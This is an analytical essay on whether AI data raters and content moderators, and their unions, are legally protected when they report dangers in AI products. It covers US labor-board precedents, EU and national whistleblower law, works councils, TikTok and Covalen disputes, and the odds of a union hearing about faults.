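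The labor board ordered the company to take back one man who had played no part in the leaflets, but not the other nine. The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. Burton (1953), in *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers*, called disloyalty the most "elemental" cause for dismissal and described the leaflets as a "sharp, public, disparaging attack" on the company's product. The technicians lost even though the board had found that they had not deliberately misrepresented the facts. They claimed to speak for the public, but the majority treated this as a reason to separate the leaflets from the labor dispute.

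In dissent, Justice Frankfurter warned that vague ideas such as loyalty would leave later cases to the personal judgment of board members and judges. The decision also left open whether the technicians would have kept their protection if they had mentioned the dispute, or would have lost it anyway for attacking the product. Burton's opinion supports both readings.

### The sick-day posters

In 2011, sandwich makers in Minnesota tested whether the law protects workers who speak together about a product. They worked for MikLin Enterprises, which ran ten Jimmy John's shops around Minneapolis and St. Paul. MikLin gave them no paid sick leave and required anyone who was ill to find a replacement. Their union, the Industrial Workers of the World, designed a poster showing two identical sandwiches, one described as made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one. On it, the union asked customers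 whether they could tell the difference and explained that the workers had no paid sick days.

On March 10, the workers sent the poster to more than 100 media contacts and threatened to put up thousands of copies unless the owners discussed sick leave. MikLin changed its policy six days later. Workers who could not find a replacement would get penalty points and be fired at four points in a year, and nobody was allowed to work within 24 hours of having flu-like symptoms. The new policy gave no paid leave, so the workers put up the posters with a manager's phone number on them. MikLin fired six organizers and gave written warnings to three workers who had helped them.

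The labor board ruled for the workers. Under its test, a public appeal keeps its protection if it relates to an ongoing labor dispute and is not "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" as to lose it. The board counted an appeal as disloyal only if the workers' motive was malicious, and these workers' motive was to get sick pay. A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the ruling two to one.

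The full court then reversed it. Loken (2017), in *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, accepted that the posters concerned a labor dispute but held that this was not enough to protect the workers. The critical question was whether they had reasonably targeted the employer's labor practices or had "indefensibly disparaged" its product. Loken reasoned that customers who stay away because a company treats its staff unfairly will return when the dispute ends, but customers who think the food is unsafe may not. He also found the campaign misleading because workers could call in sick, though they risked discipline for it, and because an open letter sent with the press release had alleged that health code violations occurred nearly every day.

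Because the claims in *MikLin* were misleading, the case is a weaker precedent against a careful warning. Loken's argument about lasting harm is more troublesome, because he would apply it to an accurate warning too. But his argument fits badly when a company's treatment of its staff is what makes its product dangerous, because changing the treatment removes the danger, and the workers can tell customers so.

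Other courts have disagreed with the Eighth Circuit. In a 2016 case about DirecTV, the appeals court in Washington read *Jefferson Standard* as a decision about technicians who hid their labor dispute, a reading that would have helped the sandwich makers. The Harvard Law Review's comment *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. NLRB* (2018) favors that reading. It objects that the Eighth Circuit removes protection from the very appeals that are effective enough to pressure an employer, and it would apply the disloyalty rule only when workers fail to connect their criticism to a labor dispute. This would clearly protect the sandwich makers, but not workers whose only concern is the product.

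### Three statements by raters

Suppose some raters, all employees of the same vendor, post a statement on social media under their own names, and the vendor fires them for it. The statement might take any of these forms:

- "Agency raters earn a third less than their colleagues for the same work. Help us win equal pay."
- "We get three minutes to check medical answers that need ten. Help us win more time, because people may act on the mistakes we miss."
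- "This chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine. Don't ask it about your health."

| Subject | The labor board's test | The Eighth Circuit's test |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Protected | Protected |
| Deadlines that make the chatbot unsafe | Probably protected | Uncertain |
| The chatbot alone | Probably unprotected | Almost certainly unprotected |

The post about deadlines closely resembles the sick-day posters because both blame a working condition for a danger to the public. Under the board's test, the request for more time connects the post to a labor dispute, and nothing in it suggests malice. Under the Eighth Circuit's test, the raters would argue that they had targeted the deadline, while the vendor would argue that they had frightened people away from the chatbot. Their wording would matter, since "Would you trust a chatbot that nobody had time to check?" makes the same point but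 sounds much more like the posters.

The outcome could also depend on which court hears the case. Either side can challenge a labor board order in the region where the alleged violation took place or in Washington, and a company can usually also challenge it wherever it does business. A vendor with remote staff across the country could probably choose the Eighth Circuit. If the raters petitioned another court at the same time, the case might be assigned by random draw, as it was in Google's dispute with the Accenture workers.

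The third post looks like the Charlotte leaflets because it mentions no labor dispute and the raters claim to speak for the public. Under *Jefferson Standard*, the raters could lose protection even if every word were true.

The raters can argue, as the technicians could not, that the chatbot belongs to the client, so criticizing it does not obviously disparage their employer's product. But the vendor could reply that it sells its services to that client and that the post threatens the contract. Existing cases do not clearly settle this. In a 2007 case that Loken cites, school bus drivers wrote to the local school committee, which was their employer's client. The labor board protected letters that were mainly about the drivers' jobs, but not letters that attacked the bus company's safety record.

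Ed Stackhouse's letter to the Senate about Bard was closest to the second post. He connected the danger to the raters' deadlines, and *Eastex* expressly allows workers to appeal to lawmakers. He would have had a good case, but Appen reinstated him before the board could rule.

These cases give raters a reason to present a danger to the public as a complaint about their own work. That is often honest, because short deadlines cause mistakes. But some dangers have no connection to working conditions. For example, the reviewers who found strangers' phone numbers in conversations with Meta's chatbots would have trouble explaining how this harmed them as employees. Presenting a warning as a labor grievance may also make the public take it less seriously.

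State whistleblower laws can protect workers in addition to Section 7. New York's, for example, protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health. These laws vary, but they generally protect a report to someone in authority better than a public post.

### Contractors and others without section 7 rights

Congress excluded independent contractors from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947. A platform could therefore close the accounts of contractors who posted the statement about pay, and section 7 would not protect them, whether or not they had also criticized the product.

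Even if a contract calls a worker independent, the labor board considers who controls the work, who provides the equipment, how the company pays and whether the worker really runs a separate business. A worker on a platform such as Outlier could point to the platform's deadlines, its tests and its power to withhold tasks. The company could answer that its workers choose their own hours and may work for competitors. In *The Atlanta Opera* (2023), the board adopted a test that made it somewhat easier to qualify as an employee, but a later board can change this again. Workers would have to win the argument over their status, perhaps years after losing their accounts, before anyone considered whether their statement was protected.

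The act also does not cover labelers in Nairobi, whose rights come from Kenyan law. Most people who label data for American AI companies may therefore be outside section 7, because of where they live or how a platform classifies them.

### The labor board in late 2026

A fired rater cannot sue under section 7, so the rater or a union must file a charge with the labor board within six months of the dismissal. The board's general counsel, a presidential appointee, then decides whether to prosecute, and no court can review a refusal. If the case goes ahead, a judge hears it, and the losing side can appeal to the board's members.

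The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. In January 2025, President Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, which left two. She returned briefly under a court order, but the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. Its regional staff could still investigate charges and hold elections, so work continued on cases such as those of the dismissed GlobalLogic organizers. But if a company lost before a judge and appealed, the board could not rule on the appeal without a quorum. The Senate restored the quorum in December 2025 by confirming two new members.

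The National Labor Relations Board could lose its quorum again. According to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the legal protection that members of independent agencies had against dismissal. The board is a little less fragile than that title suggests, because it now has four members and would lose its quorum only if two left.

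James Macy joined the board as its fourth member and third Republican in August 2026, when the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm him and give David Prouty another term (Harrison, 2026, *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB*). By custom, the board overturns a precedent only if three members vote to do so. Law360 expected the new majority to rethink many of the union-friendly decisions made under President Biden (*Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*).

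The first reversal, on September 23, concerned employees who misbehave during protected activity, such as a rater who swears at a manager in an argument about deadlines. A 2023 decision had given such employees some leeway. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*, an analysis by a law firm that represents employers, explains that the board has overturned that decision. An employer can again defend a dismissal by proving that it would have fired anyone who behaved that way. But the board relied mostly on procedural grounds, and Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* points out that this leaves the board's view of the underlying issue uncertain.

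More changes are likely. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, has published a list of 13 precedents that she wants the board to revisit, though she did not tell regional staff to send her suitable cases (Law360, *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*). *NLRB plans mass trashing of pro-worker rules* (Gruenberg 2026), a hostile account in the left-wing People's World, reports that she will begin with the curbs on mandatory anti-union meetings. She also wants to restore limits on wearing union insignia at work.

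None of these issues is product criticism. But a board majority that wanted to give employers more leeway could adopt the Eighth Circuit's test, and the post about deadlines would then be risky across the country. It may not do so, because Republican appointees do not always side with employers. Two of them joined the April 2026 order requiring Google to bargain with the Accenture workers. In June, The New Republic's *A Whiff of Rebellion From Trump's Labor Board* reported subtle signs of independence at the board but predicted that they would probably not last.

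### Union representatives in European whistleblower law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy, even if they have no personal stake in the matter. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules.

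It also covers many workers whom section 7 leaves out. Self-employed people and those who work for contractors or suppliers can report, so a vendor's labeler could report the client. If the labeler then loses work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. An NDA cannot take these rights away. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of confirming it. The American raters who wondered where their comments went had no such right to a reply.

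The directive has two important limits for data workers. It covers only breaches of certain laws, and a chatbot can give bad medical advice without anyone having broken one of them. It also mainly protects workers who report to the company or the authorities. A worker who goes to the press is protected only in some cases, such as when earlier reports brought no proper response or the public is in imminent danger.

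The directive protects a "facilitator", a person who confidentially helps someone report in a work-related context. Under its preamble, union representatives should be protected both when they report as workers and when they advise and support someone else who reports. An employer could not punish a shop steward for helping a moderator write a complaint. But a facilitator must be an individual, so this part of the directive protects the steward and not the union.

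The preamble also lists union representatives, along with lawyers and auditors, among the outsiders a company may authorize to receive reports. These outsiders must be able to guarantee independence and confidentiality. This comes close to the role of a pilots' union in a safety reporting program, but the company must first authorize the union. Otherwise, telling a union representative does not count as a report under the directive, so it does not start the three-month deadline.

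Some countries go further, including Ireland, where the Protected Disclosures Act of 2014 protects a worker who discloses wrongdoing to a union official to get legal advice. The act covers dangers to anyone's health or safety as well as breaches of law. A moderator at Covalen in Dublin could therefore describe a dangerous product to a union official and find out what the law allows before deciding whether to report it.

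In France, a 2022 law lets both individuals and nonprofit organizations, which should include unions, act as facilitators. The French labor code also gives a role to the elected staff representatives on a company's social and economic committee, many of whom belong to unions. If a worker tells one of them that the company's product seriously endangers public health, the representative must alert the employer, and the two must examine the problem together. If they disagree, or the employer has not acted within a month, the representative can take the matter to the prefect, who represents the national government in the area.

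The French procedure has most of what a data workers' body would need: someone to receive the warning, a right to an answer, a deadline and an outside official. But its wording fits factories better than chatbots, because it refers to the products or manufacturing processes that a workplace uses. A vendor could argue that the procedure doesn't apply because its workers only rate the answers of a product that another company makes.

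### AI whistleblower laws that leave unions out

American lawmakers have begun writing whistleblower rules specifically for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the companies that develop the most powerful models if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate.

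Their report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A GlobalLogic rater who noticed wrong dosages would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. The act also does not include unions among those to whom an employee may report.

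The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would suit data workers better. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and the problems they could report include a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But a worker would have to report the problem to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. If a rater told a union and the union told Congress, the rater might have to persuade a court that this counted as the rater's own report.

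Few data workers could use these laws without help, which is a good reason to give unions a part. A rater would have to work out who the legal employer is, whether an NDA applies and which official to contact. A union can learn this once and apply it for every member. It can also combine several workers' reports so that no single account identifies its author. And it is independent of the vendor, whose managers may fear losing their contract.

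Companies can reasonably object that a union bargains with the employer it would be reporting on and may be tempted to use a safety problem as leverage. The sandwich makers did this openly when they offered to hold back their posters if the owners discussed sick leave. A company could fairly ask whether a union would delay a warning about a chatbot until it had won a raise. A report might also contain users' private data or a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model, and a union, unlike a regulator, has no legal duty to protect such material. Unions may also lack the expertise to tell a serious fault from a misunderstanding.

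These objections are strongest against making a union an official recipient with the same standing as an attorney general. They are weaker against the Irish approach, which protects a worker's conversation with a union official without giving the official any power over the company. SB 53 or the federal bill could adopt that approach with a short amendment, perhaps adding a duty of confidentiality for the official. Most data workers don't have a union, so the amendment would mainly help the minority who do.

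## Works councils, European unions and cross-border alliances

Whistleblower law gives European unions only a secondary role, but labor law gives some workers' bodies in Europe stronger rights than their counterparts have in Kenya or the United States. A German works council can block certain employer decisions without striking or having to win recognition from the employer. TikTok also employed its moderators in Berlin and London directly, so their representatives dealt with the company that ran the platform instead of a vendor. These are unusually good conditions for getting a platform to act on a safety warning.

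### What a German works council can block

A works council's weakest right is the right to information, which requires the employer to tell the council in good time about plans such as introducing AI. The right to consultation also requires the employer to discuss the effects on employees and consider the council's proposals, but the employer may then go ahead without the council's agreement. Under co-determination, the employer needs that agreement on certain matters, and a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair settles any deadlock.

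Suppose a company wants to install software that times how long moderators spend on each video, and to let an AI model remove some videos by itself. The works council can refuse the timing software, because co-determination covers technology that monitors employees. It probably cannot refuse the AI model on the grounds that the model will leave dangerous videos online, because the council's legal task is to protect employees, not the platform's users. The company must still inform the council about the model and discuss what will happen to the moderators, and the council may bring in an expert at the company's expense.

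A company that plans mass layoffs must try to reach an agreement with the council on whether and how to carry them out. If the talks fail, the company can go ahead, but the conciliation board can still impose a social plan, which compensates the people who lose their jobs. A council can therefore make it expensive to replace moderators with AI but cannot prevent it.

Council members are hard to fire because the employer needs a serious reason and the consent of the council or a labor court. The union organizers at GlobalLogic had far less protection. However, council members must not disclose business secrets that the employer has marked as confidential. They may learn more about a planned AI system than their colleagues but be less free to talk about it, although whistleblower law may still allow them to report to an authority.

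### Screen breaks in Essen

TikTok's staff in Berlin needed two attempts to set up a works council. BHRRC's *Germany* reports that the company blocked the first in court because the law required an in-person election, which pandemic restrictions made impossible. The second succeeded in October 2022 with the support of the service workers' union ver.di, after TikTok dropped its opposition.

At Telus, moderators in Essen won the screen breaks and special glasses that impressed the founders of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Both concern the workers' health, though resting their eyes may also help moderators miss less. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* reports that the councils at TikTok, Telus and the vendor Majorel have all inspired organizers elsewhere. Published accounts do not mention any agreement on product safety at these companies or describe what Majorel's council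 has won.

In June 2023, Telus suspended a moderator and union member who had spoken to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, about working conditions. He was back by late October, after his union took legal action, according to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*. His return took about four months even though he had the support of a strong union and a sympathetic legal system.

### The Berlin moderators and their replacement

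In 2025, TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks restructuring. All but 15 of the jobs to be cut were in Trust and Safety, the department that moderates videos for the German-speaking region. AI and outside companies would take over the work. The union ver.di said in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) that conditions at those companies were significantly worse.

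The union called a one-day strike on July 23 and another in September. Net Influencer reported that the strikers wanted severance worth three years' salary and a 12-month extension of their notice periods. One of their slogans was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!"

They also argued that the AI was not ready. heise's *Berlin* quotes the works council saying that AI "is already making dangerous mistakes" because it does not understand context. The example was posts with rainbow flags, which TikTok's algorithm had repeatedly marked as controversial or as hate speech. According to ver.di, TikTok then removed these posts automatically or showed them to hardly anyone.

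Moderators are well placed to notice such mistakes, and this report is more specific than a general worry about AI. But it does not establish how often the mistake happened, or whether human moderators would have made it less often. It also concerns harmless posts that TikTok suppressed, whereas a regulator worried about violence or child abuse would mainly want to know what the AI had failed to catch.

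The strikers did not demand any test of the AI's accuracy. A German union can lawfully strike only for terms that a collective agreement can contain. Severance qualifies, but a platform's choice of moderation software probably does not. The works council could raise the matter in consultation but had no veto. Neither body could therefore force TikTok to negotiate over the AI's accuracy, which was the moderators' best argument for keeping their jobs.

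TikTok said it was discussing with the council a proposal to move its Trust and Safety staff into fewer locations, and pointed to €1.7 billion of spending on trust and safety that year. But it refused to bargain collectively with ver.di, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*. Having two bodies gave the workers more rights on paper, but it also let TikTok talk to the council, which cannot strike, while refusing to bargain with ver.di, which can. Accounts of the strikes record no promise from TikTok to keep the moderators or to let anyone outside the company check the AI first.

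### The London cuts reach Parliament

British unions took a similar warning to lawmakers. TikTok had cut moderation jobs in London in 2024, when the Communication Workers Union (CWU) represented 200 of its workers. In August 2025, the company announced that about 400 more jobs were at risk, shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. British law can require an employer to recognize a union that wins such a vote, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

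The TUC, Britain's national federation of unions, and the CWU wrote an open letter to the House of Commons committee that oversees science and technology. They accused TikTok of busting the union to the detriment of "user safety and the integrity of online information". The unions wanted TikTok to reverse the cuts and keep people in charge of moderation. They also asked the committee to investigate and to hear evidence from union representatives.

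The letter described the AI as "unproven", but TikTok gave a figure that seemed to suggest otherwise. *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), an article by the British investigative journalism group TBIJ, reports the company's statement that automated technology removed 80 percent of the content that broke its rules. That figure does not show how many harmless videos the technology also removed, or how serious the remaining 20 percent were. Most of the 80 percent may well be the videos that were easiest to recognize.

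AI was only part of the plan, since agency workers in other countries would also replace some of the London moderators, according to a Sky News report carried by Channel 103. Anyone judging the danger to British users would need to compare how often the London staff and their replacements missed harmful videos, using records that TikTok has but the unions lack.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, soon questioned TikTok in a letter dated October 28, 2025, which the committee published as *Correspondence from Chair to TikTok* (2025). TikTok replied on November 7, and the committee published that letter too. The unions had thus helped to get a written answer about safety staffing from the company that ran the product, whereas the Berlin strikers had got nothing comparable.

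But a parliamentary committee cannot order a company to keep its moderators. The TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, complained in Workplace Journal's *TUC urges TikTok to come clean as MPs investigate AI-driven job cuts* (2025) that TikTok had repeatedly failed to give a good enough answer about users' safety. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, has stronger powers because it can demand information and fine platforms, but it does not appear to have opened a formal case over the cuts.

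TikTok went ahead with the dismissals, and some of the moderators brought claims in an employment tribunal, alleging unfair dismissal and a breach of trade union law. TikTok rejected the allegations. The tribunal can decide why TikTok dismissed the moderators and award them compensation, but it cannot decide whether the platform became more dangerous without them, so a win for the moderators may not make users any safer.

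### The people who check Meta's AI in Dublin

Covalen's workers in Dublin have a weaker position because they work for a vendor. The company moderates content for Meta and helps train and test Meta's AI. According to the Irish Communications Workers' Union (CWU, 2026), benefits for Covalen's roughly 2,000 workers shrank during 2025 while productivity demands grew. In November 2025, Covalen proposed about 300 redundancies, though it later reduced the number and moved some people to other roles.

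Members of the union struck in December and again in January. They wanted union recognition as a way to win job protection, higher pay, better redundancy terms, paid sick leave and more remote work. Their demands did not include changes to Meta's AI or a way to report its faults.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use advanced AI systems to reduce its reliance on outside firms for moderation. The following month, Covalen put about 720 more jobs at risk. Most were in an AI project, according to RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts*, so people who had helped train or check AI for Meta could lose their jobs as Meta relied on it more. Together, the two rounds threatened about half of the workforce.

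The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* put union membership at more than 300, or about 15 percent of the 2,000 workers. Members struck for a day in May over recognition and redundancy pay, and planned two more strikes that month. They also protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters, because Meta's decision had led to the cuts, and asked the government to make Covalen negotiate. Irish law does not oblige an employer to recognize a union, even one with a majority.

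A strike is also a weak threat when the client is already reducing the work. If Covalen's testers stop for a day, Meta loses a day of checks on its AI, but it had already been planning to buy less of their colleagues' work. The testers would probably have had more influence while Meta still urgently needed them.

The union has begun to take an interest in AI beyond its members' jobs. On October 10 and 11, 2026, the branch that represents Covalen's workers held a Workers' AI Counter Summit in Dublin, days before the Irish government's own AI summit. DATA-CWU's *AI Counter Summit* (2026) announced the event under the slogan "Workers Against Slopaganda" and argued that workers should have a say in decisions about AI. This aim is wider than redundancy pay, but a public meeting does not oblige Meta to respond.

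*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes a union drive at Google DeepMind in London that involves about 1,200 direct employees who are hard to replace. The drive's supporters want a right to refuse certain projects, such as technology that lets armies automate killing. DeepMind argues that bargaining covers only matters such as hours and holiday pay, so even workers with far more leverage than those at Covalen may not be able to negotiate over what their employer builds.

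### Eight protocols for moderators

A client can move moderation from Dublin or Berlin to a cheaper country, so unions have tried to organize across borders. The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators began in Nairobi on April 30, 2025, with unions from Ghana, Kenya, Turkey, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines. It aims to run joint campaigns, research health risks and bargain with both technology companies and their vendors. At the launch, a Telus worker from Turkey illustrated the need to bargain with both, saying that when moderators there complained about working conditions, managers told them that TikTok, the client, required those conditions, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025).

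The alliance's main document is a set of eight protocols that it wants technology companies to apply throughout their supply chains. UNI Global Union, the federation behind the alliance, based them partly on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. The first protocol would limit exposure to extreme material to one hour a day and five hours a week. Others would remove speed targets for such material, provide counseling for two years after a contract ends, and set up elected health and safety committees. The rest cover training, stable jobs and living wages, migrants' rights, and the right to organize.

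All eight concern the workers' safety and rights. None would require a company to accept or answer reports about dangerous posts or AI models. The health and safety committees would audit risks to the moderators.

Dropping the speed targets would probably help users too. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI that daily targets had more than doubled in a year, so moderators watched videos at two or three times normal speed.

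The protocol on training also allows companies to use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to protect "proprietary information or client content", but not to prevent workers from discussing their health or working conditions. A moderator could then tell a therapist or a union about nightmares without fear of a lawsuit, but might still be unable to show anyone the post that caused them or the rule that allowed it to stay online. The protocol adds that NDAs must not stop moderators from reporting "harmful practices". On a generous reading, that phrase could cover a dangerous product, although everything around it is about work.

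This was probably a sensible bargaining choice, because companies can accept an exception for health more easily than one for client content. But it leaves the secrecy around the product largely intact.

The protocols are not binding until a company adopts them. UNI found several cases in which companies threatened to move the contract to another country after workers raised concerns or tried to organize. An alliance with members in the new country could make that threat less effective. The alliance would not help if the client moved the work to a country with no member union, or to an AI system.

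### Teleperformance's agreement with UNI

Teleperformance, one of the largest vendors, has gone further than any promise in the protocols by signing a contract with UNI Global Union. The agreement, dated December 1, 2022, covered 440,000 employees in 88 countries. The company promised to respect the right to organize, give union representatives access, and be open about how it monitors staff. The two sides began in Colombia, El Salvador, Jamaica, Poland and Romania.

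Nearshore Americas' *Breakdown* describes how a labor complaint moves upward under the agreement. A union representative takes it to local management and then to the country manager. If neither resolves it, UNI contacts someone Teleperformance appointed at a higher level. The complaint then goes to a review meeting with two representatives from each side, then to a mediator if both sides want one, and finally to an arbitrator whose decision is binding. A worker who distrusts a local manager can therefore get a complaint to someone who does not answer to that manager.

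The agreement's known safety commitments are about protecting workers. UNI and Teleperformance set up a working party on health and safety, and UNI described the planned group on content moderation in terms of workers' well-being. No known clause covers dangers to a platform's users.

A moderator in Bogotá who believes that one of TikTok's rules leaves up videos that encourage self-harm could use the procedure to complain that the videos are making the moderator ill. If the complaint were only that the videos endanger teenagers, Teleperformance could answer that this is not a labor matter. Even if an arbitrator heard the case, the arbitrator could not order TikTok to change the rule, because TikTok did not sign the agreement.

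In return, UNI accepted limits on its publicity. Before it publishes damaging information about Teleperformance on a union or employment matter, it must tell the company and give it a chance to respond and perhaps fix the problem. It must also wait a reasonable time before suing over labor issues. According to Nearshore Americas, UNI agreed that its campaigns would include strategies to keep Teleperformance competitive. These limits bind UNI, but not necessarily its member unions or the workers.

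Giving notice before publication is reasonable, and security researchers often do the same when they find a flaw in software. The clause may also have helped persuade Teleperformance to sign. But it could delay a warning that involves both working conditions and product safety, such as one about deadlines that cause moderators to miss child abuse. It also gives the federation a reason to avoid criticism that might end the agreement.

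The agreement has produced results for workers. Moderators in Colombia have won a collective agreement, and Teleperformance's Irish branch recognized the CWU in May 2025. UNI Global Union's *Global agreement in action* (2025) stresses that Irish law had not required this recognition. Months later, CWU members at Covalen were striking for recognition there.

The agreement has worked less well in the United States. Interpreters at LanguageLine, a Teleperformance subsidiary, asked for an elected health and safety committee, which their union believes the agreement requires. According to CWA's *Speaking of Safety*, the company answered that it already had one, but none of the workers had heard of it. In a spring 2026 survey of 245 interpreters at two Teleperformance subsidiaries, reported in the same publication, three quarters feared retaliation if they raised concerns about their conditions.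 The union ran the survey while organizing these workers, so the figure may be too high for the workforce as a whole, but it suggests that the agreement signed in Paris had not reassured many of them.

The three-year agreement had expired by July 2026. The two sides had not agreed to renew it, largely because they disagreed about whether it should apply in the United States, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Letter to Teleperformance from Financial Officers re* (2026). In the letter, officials from New York and Illinois, writing as shareholders, urged the company to renew the agreement, which they thought had been largely successful elsewhere. Like the pilots' safety reporting programs, the agreement depended on both sides continuing to want it.

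### Data Workers United

Data Workers United, the newest cross-border body, is open to data workers who have no union. More than 100 people attended its online launch in late November 2026. Data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany launched it with the DAIR Institute and Superrr, a Berlin nonprofit that has supported works councils at TikTok and Meta. Its funding comes from the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, a philanthropic organization in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

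Over the next two years, the network plans to connect data workers, offer them training and help them in labor disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in the autumn of 2027. Workers at the launch asked for visibility and recognition, and DAIR's research director, Milagros Miceli, spoke of fighting for pay, protection and respect. The network's announced aims do not include reporting faults in AI products.

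Like the Data Labelers Association, the network can admit freelancers but has no power to make a company bargain. It can include people in countries where organizing is dangerous, and it would survive a vendor losing a contract. Its members could compare what they see at different vendors, which few of them can do now, but they would have to find their own way to get an AI company to listen.

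## Whether a data workers' body could act as a reporting intermediary

Data workers' unions and associations mostly bargain, campaign and sue over working conditions. To act as a trusted intermediary, one of them would have to take reports of dangerous AI products in confidence and get them to someone who can fix the problem. The argument that it could do so has five premises:

1. Data workers see facts that matter for the safety of AI products.
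2. They will tell a collective body things they would not tell their employer.
3. The body can protect them when they do.
4. It can sort serious reports from weak ones.
5. Someone with power over the product will accept the reports and act on them.

The argument depends on all five, because a warning goes no further if any step fails. None holds for every worker or every fault, which raises the questions of where each fails and whether a better reporting system could fix it.

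### Faults that ratings do not record

The premise that data workers see important facts seems the safest of the five, but it faces a good objection. Finding bad answers is a rater's job, so when a rater marks a dangerous dosage as wrong, the client already has that rating, along with thousands of others and its own test results. A union that forwarded the same answer would add nothing, and the client may never release that version of the model.

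This is right about most single answers. Data workers can add more about the process behind the ratings, such as a deadline that makes checking impossible or a filter that leaves faces visible. Rating forms usually have no box for these problems. The client wrote the guidelines, but its engineers may not know what happens when tired people apply them quickly.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries. They distinguish an incident, which harmed someone or nearly did, from an issue, which is a flaw that could lead to an incident. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) similarly defines an AI hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm. A three-minute limit on checking medical answers fits that definition even if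 it has not yet led anyone to take a wrong dose.

Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study supports human reporting in general more than reporting by raters, because it was not about data workers. The case for reporting by raters will also weaken if clients hand more of the rating to AI, because fewer people will see the raw output.

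### Sixty members among 1,800 raters

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity showed that some workers will tell a union about faults in a product, and its web page invites other North American data workers to tell their stories. But people who answer a union's survey probably trust unions already. In February 2025, only about 60 of GlobalLogic's roughly 1,800 raters belonged to the union.

Suppose ten of those raters notice the same fault, and that members are neither more nor less likely than their colleagues to notice it. The chance that any one witness is not a member is 1,740/1,800, or 29/30. The chance that at least one of the ten is a member is therefore

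1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29, or 29 percent.

So the union would not hear about seven in ten such faults, even if every member who saw one reported it. If only half of the members were willing to report, the chance of the union hearing about a given fault would fall to about 15 percent.

| Members among 1,800 raters | At least one of ten witnesses is a member | At least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (3.3%) | 29% | 4% |
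| 180 (10%) | 65% | 26% |
| 540 (30%) | 97% | 85% |

The last row is the share of workers whose signatures the US labor board normally requires before it holds an election. If ten people had seen a fault, a union strong enough to ask for a vote would almost always have at least one of them as a member. It would still miss 70 percent of the faults that only one person had seen.

Assuming that membership is independent of what a worker sees probably overstates the union's chance of hearing about a fault, because people recruit colleagues they know, who often work on the same project. If all 60 members belonged to one team of 180, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one of ten witnesses in that team was a member, and no chance in any other team. Averaged over ten teams of equal size, the chance is about 10 percent. A union is therefore more likely to hear about faults if it has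 a few members on every project than if it has many on one.

The simplest remedy is to accept reports from nonmembers. NASA does not ask pilots whether they belong to a union, and a data workers' association could do the same. Its reach would then depend on how many workers had heard of it and trusted it. It could be useful even as a minor channel. Wei and Heim describe the FAA's records of aircraft hitting wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent.

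Trust is harder to fix. Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal persists even when reports are anonymous. They cite a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, while only 10 percent had told a government agency. Consumers risk much less than raters, but the poll suggests people complain to whoever is nearest. For a rater, that person is usually a supervisor at the vendor, unless a colleague on the same project is known to take reports for the union.

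### Three people handled the answer

Removing a reporter's name gives only limited protection, because the client or vendor can look up who handled the answer that the report describes. If three raters handled it, each has a one-in-three chance of being the source, assuming that nothing else points to one of them. If only one is a known union member, suspicion will fall on that person. A court would want better evidence, but a vendor can let a short contract lapse without any, and it could drop all three raters.

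Pooling reports can help hide who made them, but only if the union does it carefully. Suppose five raters report the same fault in five different answers, each handled by a separate group of three. If the union forwards all five answers, there are 15 suspects in total, but each rater who reported is still one of only three who handled a particular answer, so pooling has not made them harder to identify.

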